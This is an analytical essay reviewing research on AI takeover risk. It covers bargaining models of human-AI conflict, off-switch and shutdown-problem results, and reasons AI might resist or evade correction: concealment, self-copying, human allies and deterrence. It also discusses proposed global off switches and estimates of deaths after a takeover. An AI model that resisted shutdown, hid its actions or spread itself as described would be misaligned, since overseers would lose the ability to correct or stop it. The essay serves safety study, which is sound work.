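Even in the Goldilocks zone, an AI system would have less reason to use force if it could get what it wanted through trade. Countries often buy from each other what they could try to take by war, partly because war is expensive and the aggressor may lose. People would probably fight back against an AI system that attacked them, using whatever AI they still controlled. If there were several powerful AI systems, people might also find allies among them.

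Trade can make war less attractive too, because war interrupts it. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. This suggests that trade would do the most to prevent war if there were only one advanced AI. But people can find AI allies only if there are several, so it is hard to tell which situation would be safer.

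Wars also happen when peace would suit both sides better. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains this with a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon developed for wars between countries. Suppose AI systems and humans are competing for resources worth 100, the AI systems have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI systems can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and humans can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the AI systems between 50 and 70, and humans the rest, is better for both than war.

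Goldstein thinks several common causes of war would be especially strong in this case. The two sides may disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure and humans and AI systems have never fought a war. If the AI systems put their chance of winning at 80%, they will want at least 70. If humans think the chances are even, they will give up at most 60, so no deal satisfies both.

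The balance of power may also be changing. If the AI systems will have a 90% chance of winning a war next year, they will then want at least 80, which leaves humans with at most 20. Humans who expect this would do better to fight now. A war may also be hard to limit once it starts. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a border because both sides have cities and borders, but AI systems may have neither.

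The model applies only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein points out that it does not apply, for example, to people stepping on anthills. If AI systems were certain to win a war at no cost, they could expect to get the full 100 by fighting, and humans would have nothing to bargain with.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems and humans would end up in conflict by default. People would want to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals conflict with theirs. The system would then have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to act quickly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

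Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But courts could enforce smaller deals, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine. Over many years, each side could gain more from these deals than from defeating the other.

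This depends on humans having something that AI systems would rather buy than take. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have it for longer than many people expect, partly because they may stay better than AI at some valuable activities. Economists would add that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, objects that this principle helps only people already protected against force.

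Suppose a farmer grows food worth £2,000 a year on a field where an AI system could generate electricity worth £50,000. If the law protects the farmer, the system can rent the field for £10,000 and both gain. Without any protection, it can take the field and save the rent. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would provide legal protection, but this would have to keep working once AI systems were stronger than the courts.

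People could also lose some of their power through peaceful trade. Bales mentions critics who say that the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, and China's Belt and Road Initiative use economic ties to gain power over countries. AI systems might do the same. But someone who expects this has to explain how ordinary trade would lead to disempowerment, which is harder than explaining how a war would.

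### Taking what people need

AI systems could disempower people without seeking power over them. They would need resources to pursue their goals, and some ways of getting them leave less for everyone else. A company that invents a better way of mining copper may increase the supply for everybody, but one that buys up the last accessible deposits leaves none for its rivals. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who made the more general point that people who change the physical world, for example by planting trees or poisoning forests, also change the conditions in which others live.

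This argument doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone. An AI system that doesn't need human workers and isn't threatened by human anger might still have a use for the land on which people grow their food.

The argument depends on AI systems seeking a lot of resources, individually or collectively. Bales quotes an extreme version from Yudkowsky, who wrote that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Taken literally, this describes an AI that seeks so much that it would use even the matter in human bodies, and Bales thinks it far from established that any AI will be like that. A system that sought much less could still incapacitate people by taking most of the farmland or fresh water.

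An AI system with access to the resources of space might still take Earth's. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the system would lose very little by leaving that light to humans. But if its goals always favored more resources and gave no weight to people, it would do slightly better by taking that light too, unless it had some other reason not to.

### If humans keep Earth and AIs take the galaxy

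Bales describes a case in which AI systems do have such a reason. Humans keep control of most of Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The systems might hold back because they care a little about people, contrary to Bales's earlier assumption. Or humans might have weapons so destructive, and so likely to survive a first strike, that taking Earth wouldn't be worth the risk.

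People in this case are not incapacitated, because they have what they need to live well and even to run a flourishing civilisation of their own. They aren't actively dominated either, as long as the AI systems don't interfere with them. Whether the systems dominate them in Pettit's sense probably depends on why the systems don't interfere. If humans are safe only because the AI systems care about them, they live at the systems' mercy, but if human weapons deter an attack, humans have some power of their own.

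Humanity is still disenfranchised, because it has no say in almost everything civilisation does. But people would have at least as much control over Earth as they have now, and they have never controlled the rest of the galaxy. They would lose only the influence they would otherwise have gained. Someone who expects humans never to settle other stars could reasonably say that people had lost nothing.

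Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer is hard to separate from whether the situation is undesirable. He also considers a society in which humans and AI systems live together but the AI systems have most of the control. This might be just if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, but that wouldn't mean people should want to create such a society.

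### How much the argument has to assume

Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms require extremely powerful AI systems. If AI systems are far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, he thinks the case that they would disempower humans is relatively strong. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and regards the matter as unsettled.

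Bales ends with ten uncertain claims that bear on the question, including that people will fail to control AI systems' goals, that they will willingly hand these systems a lot of power, and that force will work better than cooperation. He says that radical disempowerment could happen without all ten being true. The argument about resources, for instance, doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone or on force being the best way to get people to work. Multiplying the ten probabilities together would therefore make the risk look much too small.

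The best reply to Bales probably starts from that argument, because it doesn't require most AI systems to be insatiable. If a thousand systems stop acquiring resources when they have enough and one doesn't, that one could eventually hold most of them. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems that keep working on difficult, open-ended problems instead of settling for an easy result. But the other thousand systems might stop it, either to protect their own resources or because some of them cared about people.

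Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* avoids the equivocation because in his argument misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity, so it doesn't matter whether one party's gain in power is always another's loss. But an AI would have a reason to try only if people threatened it or had something it wanted, and if the downsides of trying weren't too great. Whether these conditions hold is largely what Bales thinks is unsettled.

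*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines power-to more exactly. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney finds that the usefulness of power is most helpful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may help little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Like Bales, he finds the case for worry strongest where AI is most powerful.

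Tarsney's definition also helps show when one agent's power-to comes at another's expense. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at another's expense. But if two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, they can't both have the power to get what they want. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power comes at least partly at others' expense whenever agents have different aims and won't defer to each other, though he doesn't prove it.

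This partly closes the gap that Bales found in the simple argument. A misaligned AI system and its developers might both want a cure for cancer, and either could become better at finding one without loss to the other. But they might disagree about whether the system should keep running, and the system can be sure of staying on only if the developers cannot switch it off.

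## Why people might be unable to switch the systems off

An obvious objection to the idea of AI takeover is that people could cut the power to a system that misbehaved. Alan Turing mentioned this remedy in a 1951 radio talk, but said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

If the remedy works, the argument from control to catastrophe fails at its second step, because people who lose control can get it back. There are four reasons why it might not work:

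- The system may have a reason to resist.
- People may not find out in time that they need to act.
- They may lack the means to stop the system once they know.
- They may be unwilling to stop it, because they depend on it or cannot agree among themselves.

These reasons are connected. A system that has a reason to resist being switched off also has a reason to hide what it is doing and to make itself hard to remove. Without that reason, it would be much less worrying, even if it ran on a million computers, because its operators could just tell it to stop.

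### A machine that is unsure what people want

An AI system would have a reason to resist being switched off because it needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, looked for a design that would give a robot no reason to resist being switched off. In their model, a robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the owner to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the owner, but only she knows U, the action's value to her.

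Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth, on average:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the owner will block the action in exactly those cases where it would hurt her. The general result, where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, is:

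E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to a rational owner, who picks the better of U and 0 in each case. The right side is the best the robot can do alone, when it must make one choice for all cases. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm, even if it is 99% sure it would help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

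The robot accepts shutdown because the owner's decision to press the switch is evidence that the robot's action was a mistake, so the design needs no special rule about off switches. A power cut caused by lightning would not provide that evidence.

### Owners who make mistakes or know less

People make mistakes, however. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

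which falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e is greater than 0.4. This robot would put up with an owner who was only slightly better than a coin toss. A more confident robot would be less tolerant. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes one that thinks a hotel's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the robot might mishear the answer. With these figures, a chance of just over 1.2% of mistaking yes for no, or no for yes, is enough to make asking the worse choice.

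Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × P(C)

R measures how sharply the owner's chance of approving rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's own best guess. So the robot gains most from deferring when it is very uncertain and the owner's choices closely follow what is good for her. It loses by deferring if it already has a firm view and she often overrules it more or less at random.

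Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. This seems right, but it is uncomfortable if AI systems might one day rate adults' judgement as low as we rate toddlers'.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because it would then not know which actions were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* treats the owner's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

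Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error. Neth shows that a robot may not value information at all if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. The owner knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

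| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an overall average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an assistant whose only goal is to help will bypass a perfectly rational owner half the time.

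The owner benefits from this and loses no power. But from the outside, she can't easily tell a helpful assistant that skips the question from a misaligned one. There is no simple remedy, either. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

A more basic limitation is that the robot in all these models is trying to serve its owner. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose programmers have told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The programmers expect that they can voice their displeasure if something goes wrong. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would investigate. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about how to reach the goal, not about whether the goal is right.

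### Designing agents that accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure any systems it builds are corrigible too.

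They tried to achieve a small part of this with a shutdown button. The agent earns points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. How many points should shutting down be worth? Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 from its work and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. By giving up 5 points' worth of work, it can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected scores are:

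| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

If shutting down is worth 20 points to the agent, it will give up points to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 200, it will give up points to get somebody to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen. At 100, it leaves the button alone because it doesn't matter to the agent whether anyone presses it. But it wouldn't give up even one point to repair a broken button, which a corrigible agent would do. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

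They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still had a reason to deceive its programmers would look for a way that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty is more general. He proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The agent therefore has to have no preference either way, which is hard to arrange in a useful agent.

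Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three, and a short run with four to a long run with three. It can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to care about the button.

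An agent that will never give up anything now for a larger gain later is nearly useless. But Thornley proves that an agent that sometimes makes this trade will also sometimes give up something now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later, and that the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

One possible solution is an agent that doesn't rank short runs against long ones. This differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if you add a biscuit, but an extra £10 of salary won't decide the matter for someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music. An agent with such gaps in its preferences could want more facts in a run of any given length but have no reason to make the run longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines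 these gaps with the approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues by adding a shutdown instruction to a game in which the machine tries to satisfy uncertain human preferences.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents along these lines to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a longer run would let an agent collect a thousand extra coins, it would still choose the short run half the time. This is a real drawback, and developers who accepted it might lose business to those who didn't. But an agent that valued every extra hour of operation at its full worth would seem to have a reason to prevent shutdown.

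Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest the opposite approach of making shutdown the AI's final goal. If such a system escaped human control and gained access to its own off button, it would press the button and do nothing else. Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent might do harm to make people press the button applies directly to this design, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious.

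### How strong the reason to resist would be

Thorstad doubts that any of this supports fears of an existential catastrophe. Thornley's theorems concern whether an agent would rather keep running in general, but those fears depend on whether it would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe and people had asked it to stop.

An AI system might prefer to keep working and yet stop when asked, because the request is evidence that something is badly wrong and because the system may care to some extent about doing what people ask. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always obey either, but that an agent would have to fail much more badly to ignore an urgent request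 and destroy humanity.

Some researchers have argued instead that most of the goals a system could have would favour avoiding shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, for instance, assume that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Since shutdown is only one of many things it could do in a new situation, most of those sets would favour something else. Thorstad objects that this treats training as no guide to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has.

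Current models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but Thorstad notes that clearer instructions often stopped the resistance and that the evidence is still very limited.

The theorems show that designers can't assume a capable agent will accept shutdown, but not how often real systems will resist. Thorstad is right that an AI that cared even moderately about people would probably stop when they raised the alarm, but it would have to believe them. In the incidents of 2026, a model kept attacking real targets partly because it interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A system like that might also find reasons to doubt a warning.

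### Finding out in time

Correction, Carlsmith's term for people noticing a system's power-seeking and stopping it, should sometimes be easy. For example, if a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the system down. But removing a system could be very difficult once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first and in more obvious ways. He calls these early failures warning shots, and would rather they happen early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from them. He thinks it is too optimistic to expect, as some people do, that warning shots will be enough to make the world deal with the problem as long as AI doesn't improve too suddenly.

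Warnings may become rarer as systems improve, even if the systems are no safer. An AI that understands why money and computers would be useful to it may also understand what would happen if somebody caught it taking them. If both kinds of understanding develop at about the same time, systems might misbehave openly only for a short time, or never. People might then conclude that early problems were due to a lack of intelligence and that better models no longer have them.

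Karnofsky compares this to a civil war. Civil wars usually have some warning signs, but people can start fighting quite quickly once they see that others will join them and that they might win. Until then, few see any point in starting a fight they would lose.

Even an open attack might be hard to interpret. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response. Real officials would face the same problem, probably with less time and with no organiser to tell them that AI agents were responsible.

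### The means to stop them

Karnofsky estimates that the machines used to train a human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, which suggests that numbers alone could make AI hard to stop. He took his figures for the computing power needed to train and run the system from a report by Cotra, and assumed that the system would arrive in about 2036.

The copies would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could earn money and use it to rent more machines. The estimate is rough and depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to do the same work, there would be a tenth as many copies.

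Large numbers don't stop anybody from pulling a plug, though. At first, all the copies would be running on somebody else's machines, and if most of those were in a few data centres, people could close or destroy them. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems but expects that they could find a way round it. The obstacles that he and Carlsmith describe are of five types:

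- **Concealment:** People don't know what the systems are really doing.
- **Dispersal:** The systems run in many places, and people don't know all of them.
- **Human allies:** Some people help the systems, whether willingly, for money or because of threats.
- **Deterrence:** The systems could do so much damage that governments hesitate to attack them.
- **Dependence:** Switching the systems off would also switch off things that people need.

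AI systems that seek power would also face large obstacles to getting it. Carlsmith points out that scientific research often needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, and that factories for making computer chips cost billions of dollars. Such large projects are also hard to hide. A system that is better than the best individual humans may still be less capable than a large organisation with good technology, and it would have to get past whatever computer security existed by then.

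In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner, reviewing Carlsmith's report, thought that computing power would be an especially good target if a misaligned system started to take over. He suggests that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and that missiles could destroy the system's data centres. Carlsmith, replying in the same document, agrees that controlling chips would help, but answers that a system may not need a large share of the world's computing power once it has been trained. He adds that a company or government might be protecting the system, and that whoever had the missiles might not be convinced that they needed to fire them.

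Aschenbrenner's plan seems good against one system in a known building, but much less so against a system that has already spread, so people have also considered more drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of them for RAND: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area), a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised "tool" AI that fights the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found that none of the three was reliable, and that all involved great uncertainty, severe practical obstacles and catastrophic collateral damage.

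Hospitals, water companies and banks rely on the same electronics and networks as a rogue AI, and so do the officials who would coordinate the response. Because a shutdown would disrupt them too, a government might wait until it was certain that the AI was more dangerous than the shutdown. By then, the shutdown might no longer work.

### Help from rival AI systems

Aschenbrenner expects correction to be easy mainly because any dangerous system would appear in a world already full of other advanced AIs, which might help people fight it. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. He gives the example of China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and aims that many other countries dislike, but hasn't taken over the world. Amazon is also powerful and doesn't share all of humanity's aims, but laws and competition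 mostly direct it towards what people want.

He thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, even if nobody had solved the general problem of alignment. The US and Chinese militaries would each have very strong reasons to make sure their systems would defend against the other's. For humans to lose, both sides' systems would have to fail in similar ways and perhaps work together.

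Carlsmith replies that the failures might well be similar. If nobody knows how to build advanced systems that don't seek power, everybody who builds advanced systems will build ones that do. He also doubts that it would be easy to get a misaligned system to fight on people's behalf. People would have to control its incentives, which is much of the original problem, and they would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom to help it win.

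He also imagines a world of powerful AI systems that each try to maximise the number of clicks on a different website. Fierce competition prevents any one of them from ever winning, but humans can no longer compete with any of them.

Aschenbrenner's examples don't show that it would, because China and Amazon need human workers, soldiers and customers, and so do the rivals that hold them in check. The disagreement is about whether people and the AI tools they can trust would stay competitive with the systems they can't trust. Aschenbrenner thinks they would. Carlsmith thinks people's other advantages, such as better computer security or control of chips, would mostly give them time unless they also learned to build trustworthy systems that were just as capable.

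Aschenbrenner says that his argument would fail if AI systems deceived everybody for years while people gradually put them in charge of everything, including the armed forces. He finds this implausible, particularly the idea that rival powers would all hand their armies to the same or very similar systems.

### Willingness to use the switch

People might leave a system on even if they knew it was dangerous and could switch it off. Carlsmith illustrates this with a thought experiment about superintelligent chimpanzees. With the right incentives, the chimpanzees would design vaccines, win elections for their clients and make people billions of dollars, but they also want food and entertainment for themselves and might seize power to get more. During a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use them. Anyone who refused on principle would lose elections and markets to people who used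 them.

The pressure to keep AI systems on grows as companies and governments come to depend on them, because switching them off means doing without whatever they run. Acting alone is also difficult, because a country that shuts down its most capable systems gives up an advantage if its rival doesn't do the same, and the rival's dangerous systems keep running.

Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. Emissions were still a problem decades later, partly because many countries and companies each had reasons to keep emitting. He acknowledges that damage from AI might be more sudden and easier to blame on somebody, which would help people respond.

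But people have sometimes held back from using a technology. After several well-known accidents, countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power than they might have. Nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith thinks he would have expected in 1950. People have also avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. A serious AI incident might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and Carlsmith thinks such responses could well prevent a catastrophe.

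These cases are encouraging, but AI is probably harder to give up than any of them. Cloning a human brings little profit or military advantage, and a country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they do bring a military advantage, but they were easier to limit because the materials are scarce and difficult to make.

Aschenbrenner suggests that a frightening failure could lead to a moratorium, during which people would use safer, more specialised AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith thinks this could help but would require a lot of international cooperation. The failure would have to be frightening enough to make the world halt a hugely profitable industry, but not so serious that the AI succeeded, and few failures may meet both conditions.

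If people were unable or unwilling to remove the systems, they might try to share power with them, for example by leaving them in control of some limited area. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, because systems with long-term goals that had already taken some power would still be present and would have a reason to take more.

### A global off switch

Because many of these problems are worse in an emergency, some people want to prepare in advance a way to stop AI. MIRI's *Summary*, an April 2026 digest of a paper from the previous year, proposes that countries cooperate to build an "off switch". This would consist of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI systems and projects, and check that nobody was secretly continuing them.

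Most of the proposal concerns computer chips. Countries would monitor the location of advanced chips and restrict their use. They would also agree on which activities to ban and how to deal with violations, limit the publication of methods that would let people build superintelligence with far fewer chips, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

MIRI distinguishes the off switch from a halt, which means using the switch to stop the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI wants a long halt, but argues that people who disagree could still support the switch. It seems uncontroversial, in MIRI's view, that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wants to. Setting up the switch could take years, so starting only after a disaster might be too late. MIRI adds that there might be no warning before the disaster.

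The proposal would help most where people lack the means to switch the systems off. It could also give people earlier warning, because inspectors would know where the largest concentrations of chips were. Countries might be more willing to stop if the proposal let them check that their rivals had stopped too. MIRI calls the chip supply chain "brittle", meaning that it has weak points where governments could control it, but warns that chips will be a much less promising means of control if the supply chain expands before governments act.

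The switch would work far better on known projects than on a system already running on thousands of hijacked computers. Countries could also build it and then fail to agree on when to use it. A body that can shut down any AI project in the world would be very powerful, and MIRI recognises that centralised control could lead to lasting authoritarian rule. It thinks this risk is fairly low if many countries build the switch together, and higher if one country has already gained a decisive lead. Perhaps the largest uncertainty is whether countries competing over AI would agree to build the switch together.

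### Irreversibility as a definition or a prediction

Under Carlsmith's 2021 definition, an event counts as a takeover only if people can't undo it, while most of the other definitions leave permanence as a separate prediction. His 40% probability for the fifth premise therefore already includes the chance that people correct the problem. Multiplying his result by a separate probability that people fail to regain control would count the same thing twice. Someone using a definition without permanence, such as Cotra's, does need that separate probability to estimate the chance of a lasting loss of power.

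Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI systems will seize control of the world, and thinks people would eventually reverse four out of ten such seizures. The chance of takeover is 10% if "takeover" means any seizure, and 6% if it means only a permanent one. If engineers found a way to restore human control that would reverse nine out of ten seizures, the chance of a permanent seizure would fall to 1%, but the chance of any seizure would stay at 10%. A government that tracked only the chance of any seizure would see no benefit from the invention, even though it would prevent most permanent seizures. A safeguard that stopped systems before they seized control would lower both figures.

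People who predict that an AI takeover would last usually argue that a system has as much reason to keep power as to gain it. This is plausible, but it could be wrong about a particular takeover. If a takeover has to be permanent to count as one, the prediction is true by definition, because any takeover that people reverse is excluded.

People might also be able to switch the systems off but unwilling to do so, which makes it unclear whether their loss of power is permanent. Suppose they could end AI rule at any time by destroying every large computer, but never do because this would also close their hospitals and cut off their food supply. Their loss of power is permanent if "permanent" just means that it never ends, but not if it means that people can't end it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by treating recovery that would require extreme sacrifices the same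 as impossible recovery.

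## How many people would die after a takeover

An irreversible takeover could happen without killing anyone, as in the case of the eight billion comfortable people. Most of humanity could also die without a takeover, for instance in a war fought with weapons that AI helped to invent. A forecaster therefore needs separate probabilities for takeover and mass death, and an estimate of how likely a takeover is to lead to mass death.

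Christiano published a set of such numbers in 2023, after people misread some figures he gave on a podcast. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% systems that humans build, 7% systems that later AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
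| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other mistakes |

The 9% includes terrorism and more destructive wars. The 15% covers mistakes that leave most people alive, such as a permanent dystopia or an unwise commitment that nobody can undo.

Christiano's list doesn't include the chance that a takeover would kill most people, but it implies one:

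P(most people die, given takeover) = 11% / 22% = 50%

Christiano counts only deaths within a ten-year period but sets no time limit on takeovers. This difference hardly matters, because he expects almost any takeover to happen within those ten years.

Most people survive in 26 of the 46 percentage points he assigns to a damaged future, 11 from takeovers and 15 from other mistakes. His estimate of the chance that most people die is the remaining 20%.

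These figures are one person's guesses from 2023. Christiano said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Only the 15% figure related to his job.

### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Greenblatt gives a later and more detailed estimate in his 2025 notes on the Redwood Research blog, guessing that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explains how he gets from his assumptions to his figures, so readers can replace those they disagree with.

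The first cause of death is the takeover itself. AI systems might release a pathogen because it improves their chance of winning, or kill people afterwards to protect a weak hold on power. Failed attempts by other systems could also kill many people. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems are weaker, because a weak system has fewer ways to secure victory. But a system that still needs human allies has a reason to keep people alive. He guesses this cause would kill about 25% of people on average.

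He was partly persuaded because human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. One reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that the leaders of a human coup need people to rule over, while AI systems wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries rich in minerals need very few citizens, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while the AI might gain power slowly instead. The objection still has some force, because even those rulers need some people.

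Another reader suggested that an AI with just enough robots and factories to rebuild might start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that even a large one would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

The second cause is industrial expansion. After a takeover, AI systems might build factories and power stations so fast that they boiled the oceans or took the living world apart for materials. People would die as a side effect, much as animals do when someone clears a forest. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that this would kill a large share of humanity.

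Finally, AI systems might want to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounted to the same thing. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system could develop strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because a system that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time. He estimates an 8% chance that such preferences would cause many deaths.

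### Why a very small concern might be enough

Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if AI systems had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive. But the systems would lose little by sparing people, mainly the time it took to move them into shelters or avoid wrecking the climate. Delay matters to an AI that wants resources from across the universe, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, so the systems would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually use.

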